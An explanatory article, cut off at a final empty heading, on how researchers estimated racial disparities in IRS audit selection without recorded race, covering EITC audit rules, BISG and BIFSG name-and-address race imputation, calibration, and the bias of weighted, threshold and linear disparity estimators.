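# Finding racial disparities in algorithmic audit selection when race is not recorded

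## How tax returns are chosen for audit when race is not recorded

Tax authorities audit only a small share of the returns they receive, and software now does much of the selecting. It looks for signs of error, scores the returns that show them, and passes the highest-scoring returns to staff. Benefit agencies choose which claims to check in much the same way. If an agency checks members of one racial group more often than everyone else, there is a racial disparity in audit selection. Many agencies don't record race, so they can't measure a disparity simply by counting the checks in each group.

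The main example here is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency of the United States. It does not ask taxpayers for their race, and its automated selection does not use race. Yet *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers for tax year 2014. Even the Treasury and IRS economists on the team could not measure this difference directly from the agency's records.

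### What an audit involves

The IRS defines an audit as a review of a taxpayer's books and records to check that the return is correct. Most audits take place by mail, with the IRS sending a letter that questions one or a few items on the return and asks for supporting documents. In an office audit, the taxpayer comes to an IRS office for an interview, and in a field audit, an agent goes to the taxpayer's home or business. The costs differ greatly. In 2019 the IRS put the cost of a mail audit at about $150. It reported that a typical mail audit of a low-income worker's tax credit took five hours, while audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more averaged between 61 and 251 hours. Examiners who work by mail need no accounting skills.

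Mail audits are often hard on low-income households, although the IRS considers them less burdensome than in-person ones because taxpayers do not have to travel or take a day off work. The household has to understand the notice, find papers that prove, for instance, that a child lived in the home for more than half the year, and send them in before the deadline. If nothing arrives in time, the IRS generally disallows the item. Many of these audits also begin before the IRS pays the refund, and it withholds the credits under review until the audit ends. For some families that money is a large part of the year's income. ProPublica's 2019 article *Where in The U.S. Are You Most Likely to Be Audited* reported that such audits can last well over a year. In Mississippi, the IRS-sponsored program of free legal help had one attorney for all 82 counties.

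In the IRS's main automated program for auditing refundable credits, taxpayers never responded in between 25 and 36 percent of audits in fiscal years 2017 to 2022, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal agencies for Congress. Guyton, Leibel and colleagues (2023) found that in the years after a mail audit of this kind, people were less likely to claim the credit they had claimed before, or to file a return at all, than similar people the IRS had not audited.

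It is disputed how many of the taxpayers who did not reply were entitled to their money. IRS officials told GAO that earlier research did not point to a large number, though they accepted that some probably were. Either way, when a taxpayer does not reply to an audit that began before the refund, the IRS counts the case as one that changed the return, just as if an examiner had found an error. The IRS uses past audit results to plan new audits, so these cases can influence who is audited next.

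### The credit at the center of the problem

A large share of these audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which low- and middle-income workers claim on their tax returns. The credit is refundable, so workers who owe little or no tax still receive the money. According to Elzayn and colleagues, it is the largest cash safety-net program in the country and reaches about 31 million households at a cost of $64 billion a year. The amount rises with earnings, levels off, and then falls as income grows further. In 2014 the maximum was $496 for a worker without children and $6,143 for one with three or more, and the average claimant received $2,122.

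Children make the credit valuable and also make it hard to check. A child counts only if he or she:

- is related to the taxpayer in one of several listed ways (a son, stepchild, grandchild, niece or sibling, for example);
- lived with the taxpayer for more than half the year; and
- is under 19, or under 24 and a full-time student.

When two adults could claim the same child, tie-breaker rules decide between them. Employers report wages to the IRS, but nobody files a similar report on where a child slept. Separated parents, or a grandmother who shares a child's care with the mother, can easily get the rules wrong. Even when their claim is correct, they may have trouble proving it.

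The IRS watches the EITC closely partly because an estimated quarter of EITC payments are improper, and partly for political reasons. The high audit rate dates from 1997, when House Republicans and the Clinton administration agreed to preserve funding for the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement. The Congressional Research Service's *Audits of EITC Returns* (2022) estimates that claimants make up about two in ten individual taxpayers and four in ten individual audits.

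### Rules, scores and human review

The IRS chooses returns for audit using a mix of fixed rules, risk scores and human judgment. The mix depends on the kind of audit, with people doing more of the work in field audits. For some audits, a statistical formula compares a return with what is normal for similar returns. Examiners then read the returns that stand out and decide which issues to pursue. An earlier GAO review found that the main program for field audits of small businesses and the self-employed flagged about 1.6 million returns in fiscal year 2013, of which the IRS selected about 77,500, or 5 percent.

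EITC audits rely far more on automation. About three quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited for 2014 came through a program called the Dependent Database (DDb), and no human examiner reviewed its selections first. The program works in stages:

1. It compares each return with a set of rules. Some concern the return itself, such as a child's Social Security number that appears on more than one return. Others use outside data, chiefly a federal register of child support orders and custody, and a Social Security file that links children to their birth parents. If these sources contradict the claim, the program flags the return.
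2. A scoring model rates each flagged return. The model in use from 2009 until 2024 held 44 rules that predicted an audit would change the return, each with a confidence value learned from past audits.
3. The program ranks the returns by score and selects from the top down until it has filled the audit workload that managers set in advance.

The final step matters because the IRS flags far more returns than it can audit. In fiscal year 2017, its risk scoring identified about 6.4 million returns with a possibly mistaken EITC claim, and it closed about 326,500 EITC audits, roughly one for every twenty flags. One family may therefore be audited while another with an equally doubtful claim is not, because of a small difference in score.

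GAO found reasons to distrust some of those differences. The Social Security file covers only parents and, in general, only children born after 1998, so the IRS cannot use it to confirm a valid claim by an aunt or a grandfather. Some scores varied with the taxpayer's sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. Under the 2009 model, a return could score lower than another even if it broke all the same rules and additional ones. The IRS has since replaced that model with a machine-learning one. The criteria do not include race or home address.

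### Ordinary audits and random ones

All of the audits described so far are operational audits, in which the IRS picks a return because it expects a problem. Their results are good evidence about the people the IRS chose but very weak evidence about anyone else. Even if 80 percent of audited claims turn out to be wrong, the share of all claims that are wrong could be below 20 percent.

The IRS also conducts research audits under its National Research Program (NRP). It draws these returns at random, deliberately overrepresenting some kinds, and examines each one almost line by line. The IRS's *NRP EITC Component of the Individual Reporting Compliance Study* (2024), a section of the agency's staff manual, requires examiners to complete every eligibility question even after one answer has ruled out the claim. They must also make every effort to reach people who do not reply, and look for taxpayers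 who claimed too little. Research audits are expensive and therefore rare. They made up about 2 percent of audited returns for 2014, while roughly 780,000 audits were operational. Elzayn and colleagues pooled five years of research audits to obtain 71,878. Because the returns are drawn at random, the results can represent the whole population once analysts correct for the overrepresented groups.

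### Unequal treatment and unequal results

Race is a protected attribute, meaning that the law restricts unequal treatment based on it. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of such an attribute. For audits, Elzayn and colleagues take it to mean different audit rates for taxpayers who file identical returns and differ only in race. Disparate impact arises when a rule does not mention the attribute but burdens one group more than another. Whether a disparate impact is unlawful depends on legal tests that also weigh an agency's reasons for its rule.

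The audit disparity is the plain numerical gap, whatever its cause:

D = E[Y|B=1] − E[Y|B=0]

Here Y is 1 if the IRS audits a return and 0 otherwise, and B is 1 if the main person on the return is Black and 0 otherwise. E[Y|B=1] is the average of Y among Black taxpayers, which is their audit rate, and E[Y|B=0] is the audit rate of everyone else. If the rates are 3 percent and 2 percent, D is one percentage point. The ratio of the two rates can give a different impression, since a rate of 0.2 percent is double a rate of 0.1 percent but only a tenth of a percentage point higher.

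A rule that doesn't use race can still make D larger than zero. In an invented example, Groups A and B each have 1,000 taxpayers who claim the EITC for a child. The agency audits 4 percent of unmarried claimants and 1 percent of married ones in both groups. Group A has 700 unmarried claimants and Group B has 400.

| | Unmarried | Audits at 4% | Married | Audits at 1% | Overall audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
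| Group A | 700 | 28 | 300 | 3 | 3.1% |
| Group B | 400 | 16 | 600 | 6 | 2.2% |

An unmarried person in Group A has the same chance of being audited as an unmarried person in Group B, so there is no disparate treatment. The two groups' audit rates still differ by 0.9 percentage points. The agency would not notice this disparity because its files would show only 44 audits among 1,100 unmarried claimants and 9 among 900 married ones.

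Marital status is a realistic example. Black households in the United States have lower marriage rates than other groups, and Elzayn and colleagues note that unmarried claimants may face a higher audit risk because of the residency and relationship tests for children. The example does not show whether the 4 percent rate was reasonable. If unmarried claimants make mistakes four times as often as married claimants, the agency can defend the rate. If they make mistakes no more often, the agency is using its audits poorly, and Group A faces more of them as a result.

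### What the county maps suggested

People suspected a racial gap in audits before anyone had measured it. Bloomquist (2019), a retired IRS economist, estimated audit rates for nearly every county in the country. Eight of the ten most heavily audited counties were in Mississippi. Across those ten, 79 percent of residents were nonwhite, nearly all of them Black, and 51 percent of taxpayers claimed the EITC. In the ten least audited counties, 7 percent of residents were nonwhite and 10 percent of taxpayers claimed the credit. ProPublica turned the estimates into a map that drew wide attention. Rates were also high in largely Hispanic counties of South Texas, around Native American reservations, and in poor white counties of eastern Kentucky. An IRS spokesperson replied that the agency selects returns without regard to race or where a taxpayer lives. In a Tax Notes podcast interview, *A Closer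 Look at IRS Audit Selection Bias* (2021), Bloomquist said that leaving race and place out of the selection criteria does not address the issue, because the skew comes from which taxpayers the IRS concentrates on.

The maps could not show whether the IRS audited Black taxpayers more than others in the same position. Bloomquist had no county audit counts, so he multiplied the national audit rates for returns with and without the EITC by the number of each kind of return in every county. For tax year 2015, the rates were 1.37 percent for EITC returns and 0.37 percent for most other returns with incomes under $75,000. At those rates, a county where 51 percent of taxpayers claim the credit has an estimated audit rate of about 0.88 percent, and one where 10 percent claim it has a rate of about 0.47 percent. The ratio between those two rates is close to the ratio between the top and bottom counties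 in the article. The map therefore largely shows where people claim the EITC. Because the method gives every EITC claimant the same risk, it could not have detected a racial gap among claimants, however large.

Even real audit counts by county would not have shown the race of the people audited. In a county with many Black residents and many audits, the IRS may be auditing the Black residents or their white neighbors. EITC claiming may not have fully explained the differences in audit rates, since the Congressional Research Service noted that even among claimants, rates were higher in some southern states than in northern ones. A Treasury inspector general traced this to the IRS's filters, which flagged more returns in those states, but did not explain why.

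The IRS's files lack three pieces of information, and researchers have had to find a substitute for each. The files don't record race, so nobody can calculate the two audit rates in the formula for D directly. Researchers instead estimate race from names and addresses. The files have reliable information about errors only for the small minority of people the IRS audited, so researchers use the random research audits to study errors. The files show only whom the IRS's actual selection rules picked, so researchers use computer simulations to study rules the IRS never tried.

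## Estimating race from names and addresses

In the United States, names and addresses help predict race because racial groups differ in the names they use and many neighborhoods are segregated. Elzayn and colleagues used both to give every taxpayer a race probability, the estimated chance that the person is Black, instead of labeling anyone as Black or non-Black.

The most common method of estimating race from names and addresses is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the racial makeup of the area where they live. The IRS study used an extension, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which adds the first name. First names help most in identifying Black people, who often share surnames with white people but have more distinctive first names, according to *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023).

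### Where the numbers come from

Elzayn and colleagues needed to know how common each name is in each racial group and where each group lives. They used three sources:

- For surnames, they used a Census Bureau file that gives the racial breakdown of the people who have each surname. It covers surnames that at least 100 people reported in the 2010 census, about 162,000 in all.
- For first names, they used mortgage applications from 2007 to 2010, because US law requires mortgage lenders to record applicants' race. They followed Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, whose list covers 4,250 names.
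- For places, they used a Census Bureau survey from 2010 to 2014 that estimates the racial makeup of each census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents.

### The formula

As before, B is 1 if the taxpayer is Black and 0 otherwise. S is the taxpayer's surname, F the first name and G the block group. The surname file directly gives P(B=1|S), the probability that a person is Black given their surname.

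Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how to revise that figure after learning where the person lives:

P(B=1|S,G) = P(B=1|S) × P(G|B=1,S) / P(G|S)

The difficulty is P(G|B=1,S), the share of Black people with this surname who live in this block group. No public table breaks down the population by surname, race and neighborhood at once. BISG gets around this with an assumption: among people of the same race, surname and place of residence are unrelated. If that is true, P(G|B=1,S) equals P(G|B=1), the share of all Black people who live in the block group, which census data do show. The same step works for non-Black people. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, the result is:

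P(B=1|S,G) = P(B=1|S) P(G|B=1) / [P(B=1|S) P(G|B=1) + P(B=0|S) P(G|B=0)]

BIFSG extends the assumption to first names and multiplies each term by how common the first name is in that group:

P(B=1|F,S,G) = P(F|B=1) P(B=1|S) P(G|B=1) / [P(F|B=1) P(B=1|S) P(G|B=1) + P(F|B=0) P(B=0|S) P(G|B=0)]

### An example

The calculation is easier to follow in odds, meaning the probability of being Black divided by the probability of not being Black. In that form, the BISG formula becomes:

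odds from surname and place = odds from surname × odds in the block group / odds in the whole population

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black, and 12 percent of the national population is Black. The surname alone gives odds of 1 that a person is Black. In a block group that is 60 percent Black, the local odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The national odds are 0.12/0.88. Multiplying the surname odds by the local odds and dividing by the national odds gives 1 × 1.5 × 0.88/0.12 = 11, which is a probability of 11/12, or 92 percent.

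The 50 percent and 60 percent combine to make 92 percent because the surname is stronger evidence than it looks. If only 12 percent of the population is Black but half the people with the surname are, the surname must be about seven times as common among Black people as among others. If 22 in every 1,000 Black people have it and 3 in every 1,000 others do, a block group with 600 Black residents and 400 others would have about 13 Black residents with the surname and about one other.

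In a block group that is 3 percent Black, a person with the same surname has only about an 18 percent probability of being Black. Out of 1,000 residents, about three non-Black people and, on average, less than one Black person would have the surname.

Adding a first name that is three times as common among Black people as among others triples the odds that the person is Black. The estimate rises from 18 to 40 percent in the mostly non-Black block group and from 92 to 97 percent in the mostly Black one. A first name that is equally common among Black people and others would leave the estimates unchanged.

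### How the method developed

Researchers once estimated race from surnames alone or addresses alone. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, trace the method of combining the two to Elliott and colleagues, who published it in 2008 and 2009 to study racial gaps in health care. Imai and Khanna applied it to voter registration records in 2016. Voicu added first names in 2018 and tested the result on mortgage lending. Regulators and companies have also adopted BISG.

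### Calibration

Race probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent probability of being Black are in fact Black. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, in which the probability must equal the true share of Black people for every combination of characteristics used in the estimate. Elzayn and colleagues need the stricter version for their mathematical results. In practice, researchers can usually check only the looser one, by grouping people with similar probabilities and comparing each group's average probability with the share of its members who reported being Black.

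Calibrated probabilities can be uninformative. If a researcher gave every American a 12 percent probability of being Black, the estimates would be calibrated in the looser sense but useless for telling groups apart. Names and addresses help because they move the estimates closer to 0 or 1.

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't show whether a particular person is Black. If 100 people each have a 30 percent probability of being Black, about 30 of them are. A researcher who gave each person their most likely race would label all 100 as non-Black and misclassify about 30 of them.

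Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *ℓBISG*, measured this loss in Florida, where voters report their race when they register. When they assigned each voter the most likely race, they overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points. When they averaged the probabilities instead, they understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8 points.

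### The probabilities on the 2014 tax returns

Elzayn and colleagues had all three inputs for 73 percent of the 148 million returns, two for 24 percent, and one for about 3 percent. When inputs were missing, they used the ones they had. For the remaining 0.2 percent of returns, which had none, they used the national Black share of the population. On joint returns, they estimated race only for the primary filer.

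The average estimated probability that a taxpayer was Black was 12.2 percent, the same as the Census Bureau's estimate of the Black share of the population that year. The probability was 10 percent or less for 77 percent of taxpayers, and 90 percent or more for only 4.4 percent. Since about 12 percent of taxpayers are Black, most Black taxpayers must have had probabilities below 90 percent. A taxpayer gets a probability close to 100 percent only with very distinctive first and last names and an address in a neighborhood with a very high Black share.

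The team checked these probabilities against the race North Carolina voters had reported and found that they generally followed the true shares. But only 86 percent of taxpayers with probabilities of 90 percent or more had reported that they were Black, so the highest probabilities were somewhat too high. Using a cutoff of 90 percent would have identified just 29 percent of the state's Black taxpayers, compared with 68 percent at a cutoff of 50 percent.

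Among people who claimed the EITC, the estimated probabilities of being Black instead appeared too low. This would be expected if Black people make up a larger share of claimants than of the general population, because the name and place tables describe the general population. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, recommend replacing the national racial breakdown with that of the population under study when researchers know it.

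Elzayn and colleagues used the North Carolina records to recalibrate the BIFSG probabilities. They fitted a straight line that predicted reported race from the BIFSG probability that a taxpayer was Black. The slope was 0.83, so when two groups of taxpayers differed by 10 points in estimated probability, their actual Black shares differed by about 8.3 points. Among EITC claimants the slope was 0.92. The team then used the line to adjust every probability. The accuracy of this correction depends on how closely North Carolina resembles the rest of the country.

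### Relatives and ethnic communities

BISG needs accurate census tables and needs surname and place to be unrelated within each racial group. The second condition often fails because people live near their relatives. Suppose a surname is mostly white nationally, but a large Black family with that name lives in one town. BISG will underestimate the probability that the family's members are Black, because the national surname file does not show that Black people with that name are concentrated there.

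Broad racial categories cause similar errors. The Census category "Asian" includes people of both Korean and Chinese descent, but Greengard and Gelman (2023) point out in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* that Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian residents of Manhattan, across the river, are much more likely to have Chinese surnames.

To measure the error caused by the independence assumption, Greengard and Gelman took all of BISG's inputs from the same voter lists they tested it on, which ruled out errors in the data as a cause. In Florida, BISG understated the number of Hispanic voters in 88 percent of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all counties. It understated the number of Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90 percent of counties.

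The correction, called raking, adjusts the estimates until they add up to known totals. These totals are the number of voters with each surname in each county, from the voter list, and the racial makeup of the state's voters, from a survey. In a separate test with 2020 data, raking cut the average error from 10 to 4 percent in Florida and from 7 to 3 percent in North Carolina. A tax agency already knows every filer's surname and location, so it would mainly lack a reliable racial breakdown of filers.

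Researchers can also avoid the assumption entirely by ignoring names. As a check, Elzayn and colleagues set each taxpayer's probability of being Black equal to the Black share of the block group, and the average was 11.8 percent. The drawback is that a Black family and its white next-door neighbors get the same probability.

### Marriage and changed surnames

Many women take their husband's surname when they marry, so a married woman's surname can reflect his ancestry rather than hers. If a Black woman marries a white man and takes a mostly white surname, her estimated probability of being Black falls, and the reverse happens when a white woman takes a Black husband's surname.

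The errors that arise when women take a husband's surname largely cancel out across the country, because the census file counts people under their current surname. The probabilities can therefore stay calibrated overall while becoming less informative about women who married someone of another race. Adding the first name helps, since a woman's first name usually does not change when she marries. In the IRS data, the problem is smaller on joint returns where the husband is the primary filer, but it remains for divorced and widowed women who file alone under a married name.

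### Who counts as Black

Elzayn and colleagues used the categories in the name files, which count Hispanic people and people of more than one race as non-Black. A Black Dominican American who reports being Hispanic therefore counts as non-Black in the study, as does someone with one Black parent who reports two races. In the 2020 census, 4.1 percent of people reported two or more races and did not report being Hispanic.

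Probabilities that are accurate under these definitions can still be far too low for people who think of themselves as Black but fall outside the category. Fixing this would require name tables with different categories, not just a better formula. A smaller mismatch arises because one member of a household often fills out the census form for everyone, so the method technically predicts what that person would report about the taxpayer.

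### Old lists and unrepresentative ones

Name lists become outdated as people immigrate, marry, have children and die. A 2010 surname file was still fairly current for 2014 tax returns. But according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), all but one of the fastest-growing surnames among the top 1,000 between 2010 and 2020 were predominantly Asian. An older list understates how common these names have become and omits names that only recently reached the 100-person minimum for inclusion.

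*Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* reports that mortgage applications over-represent white and Asian people and under-represent Black and Hispanic people. Taking the racial breakdown of each first name directly from the mortgage list would therefore underestimate the probability that a person is Black. The study corrects for this by scaling each group to its census size. BIFSG largely avoids the problem because it uses the share of Black applicants who have a particular first name, which does not depend on how many Black applicants there are.

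People who apply for mortgages tend to be better off than people who claim the EITC. Elzayn and colleagues cite research finding that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes and status on average. Such names are therefore probably rarer among Black mortgage applicants than among Black EITC claimants, which could be another reason the probabilities were too low for claimants.

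Newer data should help with both problems. In April 2026 the Census Bureau published the racial breakdown of about 53,600 first names from the 2020 census, more than 12 times as many as the mortgage list has.

### Small groups and rare names

The Census Bureau's surname list leaves out names held by fewer than 100 people, and about a tenth of the population has one of these names. For them, BISG estimates race from place alone. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) found that 16 to 18 percent of Asian voters in North Carolina and Florida had unlisted surnames, compared with 10 to 12 percent of Hispanic voters and 6 to 11 percent of white voters.

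First names narrow this gap but don't close it. Dasanaike and Imai addressed it by converting names into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar for names with similar spelling or linguistic roots. They trained a model on the listed surnames and used it to estimate race probabilities for the unlisted ones. This improved the estimates, especially for Hispanic voters. A version that used the whole name did better still, because certain first and last names tend to occur together even within a racial group, whereas BIFSG assumes they are independent.

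Estimates improve when researchers use smaller areas, but Imai, Olivella and Rosenman (2022), in *Addressing Census data problems in race imputation*, note that the census often records no members of a minority group in a block where some live. The formula then gives those residents a zero probability of belonging to that group, whatever their names are. The paper's version of BISG allows for errors in the census counts, so a recorded zero no longer forces the probability to zero. The paper also adds names from the voter files of six southern states.

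*Racial and ethnic disparities in workers' compensation claims rates* does not report results for American Indian and multiracial workers because BISG is less reliable for them. This is one reason to be more cautious about applying the IRS method to other groups than about its estimates for Black taxpayers.

### Income and other context

BISG's errors also vary with wealth. Argyle and Barber found in *Misclassification and bias in predictions of individual ethnicity from administrative records* (2024) that BISG was most likely to misclassify minority voters as white if they lived in wealthier, more educated and more politically active neighborhoods. It therefore tends to give well-off Black people too low a probability of being Black. These errors can distort estimates of audit rates, which also vary with income. Dasanaike and Imai found that better estimates for unlisted surnames greatly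 reduced the pattern among voters with those surnames.

Some models add this kind of information directly. Elzayn and colleagues built a version that also used income, in 14 bands, and marital status. They had no table of race by income and marital status for taxpayers, so they estimated one from the tax data in repeated rounds:

1. They drew a race for each taxpayer at random, using the BIFSG probabilities.
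2. They counted how many people of each race fell into each combination of income and marital status.
3. They used those counts to update each taxpayer's probability, drew races again, and repeated the process many times.

The method required so much computation that the researchers ran it on only 1 percent of returns. It also keeps a form of the independence assumption, treating names and places as unrelated to income and marital status among people of the same race.

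Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also use the outcome itself to estimate race, such as a voter's party or whether a lender approved a loan. Their method starts from the census count of each race in a neighborhood and updates it with a sample of people whose race and outcome are both known. If the sample has nobody from a neighborhood, the estimate relies on the census figures. To use audits as the outcome, a tax agency would need a sample that recorded both race and audits.

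### Language models

Large language models can also predict race from names. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave several models the names and counties of 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, with equal numbers of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified 82 percent of the Black voters in Florida and 80 percent in North Carolina, compared with 49 and 53 percent for BISG.

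The comparison is somewhat unfair to BISG, which had only surnames and counties, while the models also had first names. When Dasanaike removed the first names, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o in Florida fell by 8.7 percentage points. Removing the county lowered it by only 0.6 points. North Carolina's voter file is also public, so it may have been in the models' training data. The models also returned one label per person, which brings back the problem of the 30 people in every 100 whom a single label misses.

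Chasalow and colleagues turned such guesses into probabilities. They asked a language model to list surnames typical of each group, then scored other names by how closely they resembled those on each list. The raw scores were poorly calibrated. For example, "Lee" was on the Asian list, but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black.

To correct the scores, they grouped similar names and compared how common each group was in places with different racial makeups. If names like "Lee" are common in areas with few Asian residents, most people there with those names cannot be Asian. In tests on voter files, the resulting probabilities were about as accurate and well calibrated as BISG's. The method doesn't need a table of names by race, so researchers can use it in countries that don't publish one.

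## From race probabilities to a difference in audit rates

Researchers with a race probability for every taxpayer have to turn those probabilities into audit rates for Black and non-Black taxpayers. They can assign each person to one group, count each person partly in both, or fit a line that relates audits to the race probability. The three methods can give very different estimates of the disparity from the same data.

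In an invented example, 1,000 taxpayers each have a 20 percent probability of being Black and another 1,000 each have an 80 percent probability. The probabilities are calibrated, so 200 people in the first group and 800 in the second are Black.

| Race probability | Black taxpayers | Audits | Other taxpayers | Audits | All audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 200 | 6 (3.0%) | 800 | 8 (1.0%) | 14 (1.4%) |
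| 0.8 | 800 | 28 (3.5%) | 200 | 3 (1.5%) | 31 (3.1%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 34 (3.4%) | 1,000 | 11 (1.1%) | 45 |

The true audit disparity, D, is 3.4 minus 1.1, or 2.30 percentage points. The agency can't calculate this because it knows only the race probabilities and the total number of audits in each half, 14 and 31.

### Three ways to use the probabilities

As before, Y is 1 if the agency audits a person and 0 otherwise. The person's race probability is b.

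The threshold method labels everyone whose probability reaches some cutoff t as Black and everyone else as non-Black, then compares the two audit rates:

D_threshold = (average of Y where b ≥ t) − (average of Y where b < t)

With a cutoff of 0.5, the audit rates are 3.1 and 1.4 percent, so the estimated gap is 1.70 points. This estimate is too small because each labeled group contains 200 people of the wrong race. McCartan and colleagues think using a cutoff is probably the most common method. Some analysts instead assign each person their most likely race.

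The weighted estimator labels nobody. It counts a person with a probability of 0.2 as one-fifth of a Black taxpayer and four-fifths of a non-Black one:

D_weighted = Σ bᵢYᵢ / Σ bᵢ − Σ (1 − bᵢ)Yᵢ / Σ (1 − bᵢ)

In the example, the Black group gets 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 31 = 27.6 audits among 1,000 people, a rate of 2.76 percent. The other group gets the remaining 17.4 audits, a rate of 1.74 percent. The estimated gap is 1.02 points, less than half the true gap.

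The linear estimator fits a straight line, Y = α + βb + error, and takes its slope as the gap:

D_linear = β = Σ (Yᵢ − Ȳ)(bᵢ − b̄) / Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²

Here Ȳ and b̄ are the averages of Y and b. The line predicts an audit rate of α for someone who is certainly non-Black and α + β for someone who is certainly Black. In the example, moving from a probability of 0.2 to 0.8 raises the audit rate by 1.7 points, so moving from 0 to 1 would raise it by 1.7/0.6, or 2.83 points. The estimated rates are 3.67 percent for Black people and 0.83 percent for non-Black people, and this time the gap is too large.

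### How far each estimate is from the true gap

Elzayn and colleagues derived formulas for the error that remains when the number of taxpayers is very large:

D_weighted = D − E[Cov(Y,B|b)] / Var(B)

D_linear = D + E[Cov(Y,b|B)] / Var(b)

B is 1 for a Black taxpayer and 0 for anyone else. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and zero when they have no linear relationship. Var is variance, a measure of spread. The vertical bar means "among people with the same value of what follows," and E is the average across those groups.

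E[Cov(Y,B|b)] is therefore positive if, among people with the same race probability, the agency tends to audit Black people more than others. In the example, the audit rate in each half of the population is two points higher for Black taxpayers than for others. The covariance in each half is 0.2 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.32, and Var(B) is 0.25. Dividing gives 1.28, and subtracting that from 2.30 gives the weighted estimate of 1.02.

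The weighted estimator goes wrong because it divides audits between groups using probabilities that don't take into account who was audited. It assigns 20 percent of the 14 audits in the low-probability half to the Black group, but Black taxpayers received 6 of them, or 43 percent.

E[Cov(Y,b|B)] is positive if, among people of the same race, the agency tends to audit those with higher race probabilities more. In the example, as the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the audit rate rises from 3.0 to 3.5 percent for Black taxpayers and from 1.0 to 1.5 percent for others. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.048 within each race, and Var(b) is 0.09. Dividing 0.048 by 0.09 gives 0.53, and adding that to 2.30 gives 2.83.

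The linear estimator is wrong because it attributes the whole difference in audit rates between the two halves to their racial makeup, but audit rates differ between the halves even among people of the same race.

Both formulas come from a rule that splits any covariance into a part within groups and a part between groups. The true gap equals Cov(Y,B)/Var(B). With calibrated probabilities, the weighted estimate equals Cov(Y,b)/Var(B) and the linear estimate equals Cov(Y,b)/Var(b). Splitting Cov(Y,B) by race probability gives:

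Cov(Y,B) = E[Cov(Y,B|b)] + Cov(Y,b)

Dividing by Var(B) and rearranging gives the weighted formula. Splitting Cov(Y,b) by race gives:

Cov(Y,b) = E[Cov(Y,b|B)] + D × Var(b)

Dividing by Var(b) gives the linear formula.

The weighted estimate is therefore always the linear estimate multiplied by Var(b)/Var(B), which is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36 in the example. This ratio can't exceed 1 and approaches 1 as the race probabilities move toward 0 and 1, so the two estimates always have the same sign and move closer together as names and addresses become more informative.

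### When the true gap lies between the two estimates

If both average covariances are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the linear estimate is too high, so the true gap lies between them. Each group's true audit rate also lies between its weighted and linear estimates. In the example, the Black audit rate lies between 2.76 and 3.67 percent, and the rate for others lies between 0.83 and 1.74 percent.

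The two estimates can then serve as bounds. Researchers only have to show that neither covariance is negative, whereas trusting a single estimate would require showing that one of them is exactly zero. If neither covariance is positive, the upper and lower bounds switch, and the true gap still lies between them.

The table below covers the same 2,000 people under different audit rates. In each pair, the first rate is for people with a race probability of 0.2 and the second is for people with a race probability of 0.8.

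| What affects audits | Black audit rates | Other audit rates | True gap | Weighted | Threshold | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, and names or addresses | 3.0%, 3.5% | 1.0%, 1.5% | 2.30 | 1.02 | 1.70 | 2.83 |
| Race only | 3.0%, 3.0% | 1.0%, 1.0% | 2.00 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Names or addresses only | 1.0%, 3.0% | 1.0%, 3.0% | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| Race, with lower rates at higher probabilities | 3.5%, 3.0% | 1.5%, 1.0% | 1.70 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 1.17 |

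The linear estimate is exactly right when audits depend only on race, and the weighted estimate is exactly right when they depend only on names or addresses. In the bottom row, the covariances have opposite signs and both estimates are too low, so the true gap of 1.70 lies outside the bounds. This would happen if Black people with common names in mixed neighborhoods faced more audits than Black people with distinctively Black names in mostly Black neighborhoods.

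Elzayn and colleagues had two reasons to expect positive covariances. Black taxpayers' lower marriage rates could make them more likely to be audited than non-Black taxpayers with the same race probability. Black Americans with distinctive names also have lower average incomes, which could make audit rates rise with the race probability among Black taxpayers. They tested both expectations on taxpayers whose reported race appeared in voter records.

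Even when an algorithm doesn't use race, the weighted estimator is guaranteed to be right only if the race probabilities take account of everything the algorithm uses, as McCartan and colleagues point out. The IRS's automated selection uses details about children and custody that a name and address don't reveal.

Bounds for a smaller group, such as unmarried men, require checking the signs of the covariances within that group. The race probabilities also have to be calibrated for the bounds to hold. Suppose audits depend only on race, with rates of 3 percent for Black taxpayers and 1 percent for others, but the people given probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 of being Black are really 30 and 70 percent Black. Their audit rates will be 1.6 and 2.4 percent, and the linear estimate will be 0.8/0.6, or 1.33 points, so the supposed upper bound will be below the true gap of 2 points. Elzayn and colleagues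 showed that recalibrating the probabilities with a straight line, as they did using the North Carolina records, can remove much of this error.

### Why threshold estimates are hard to interpret

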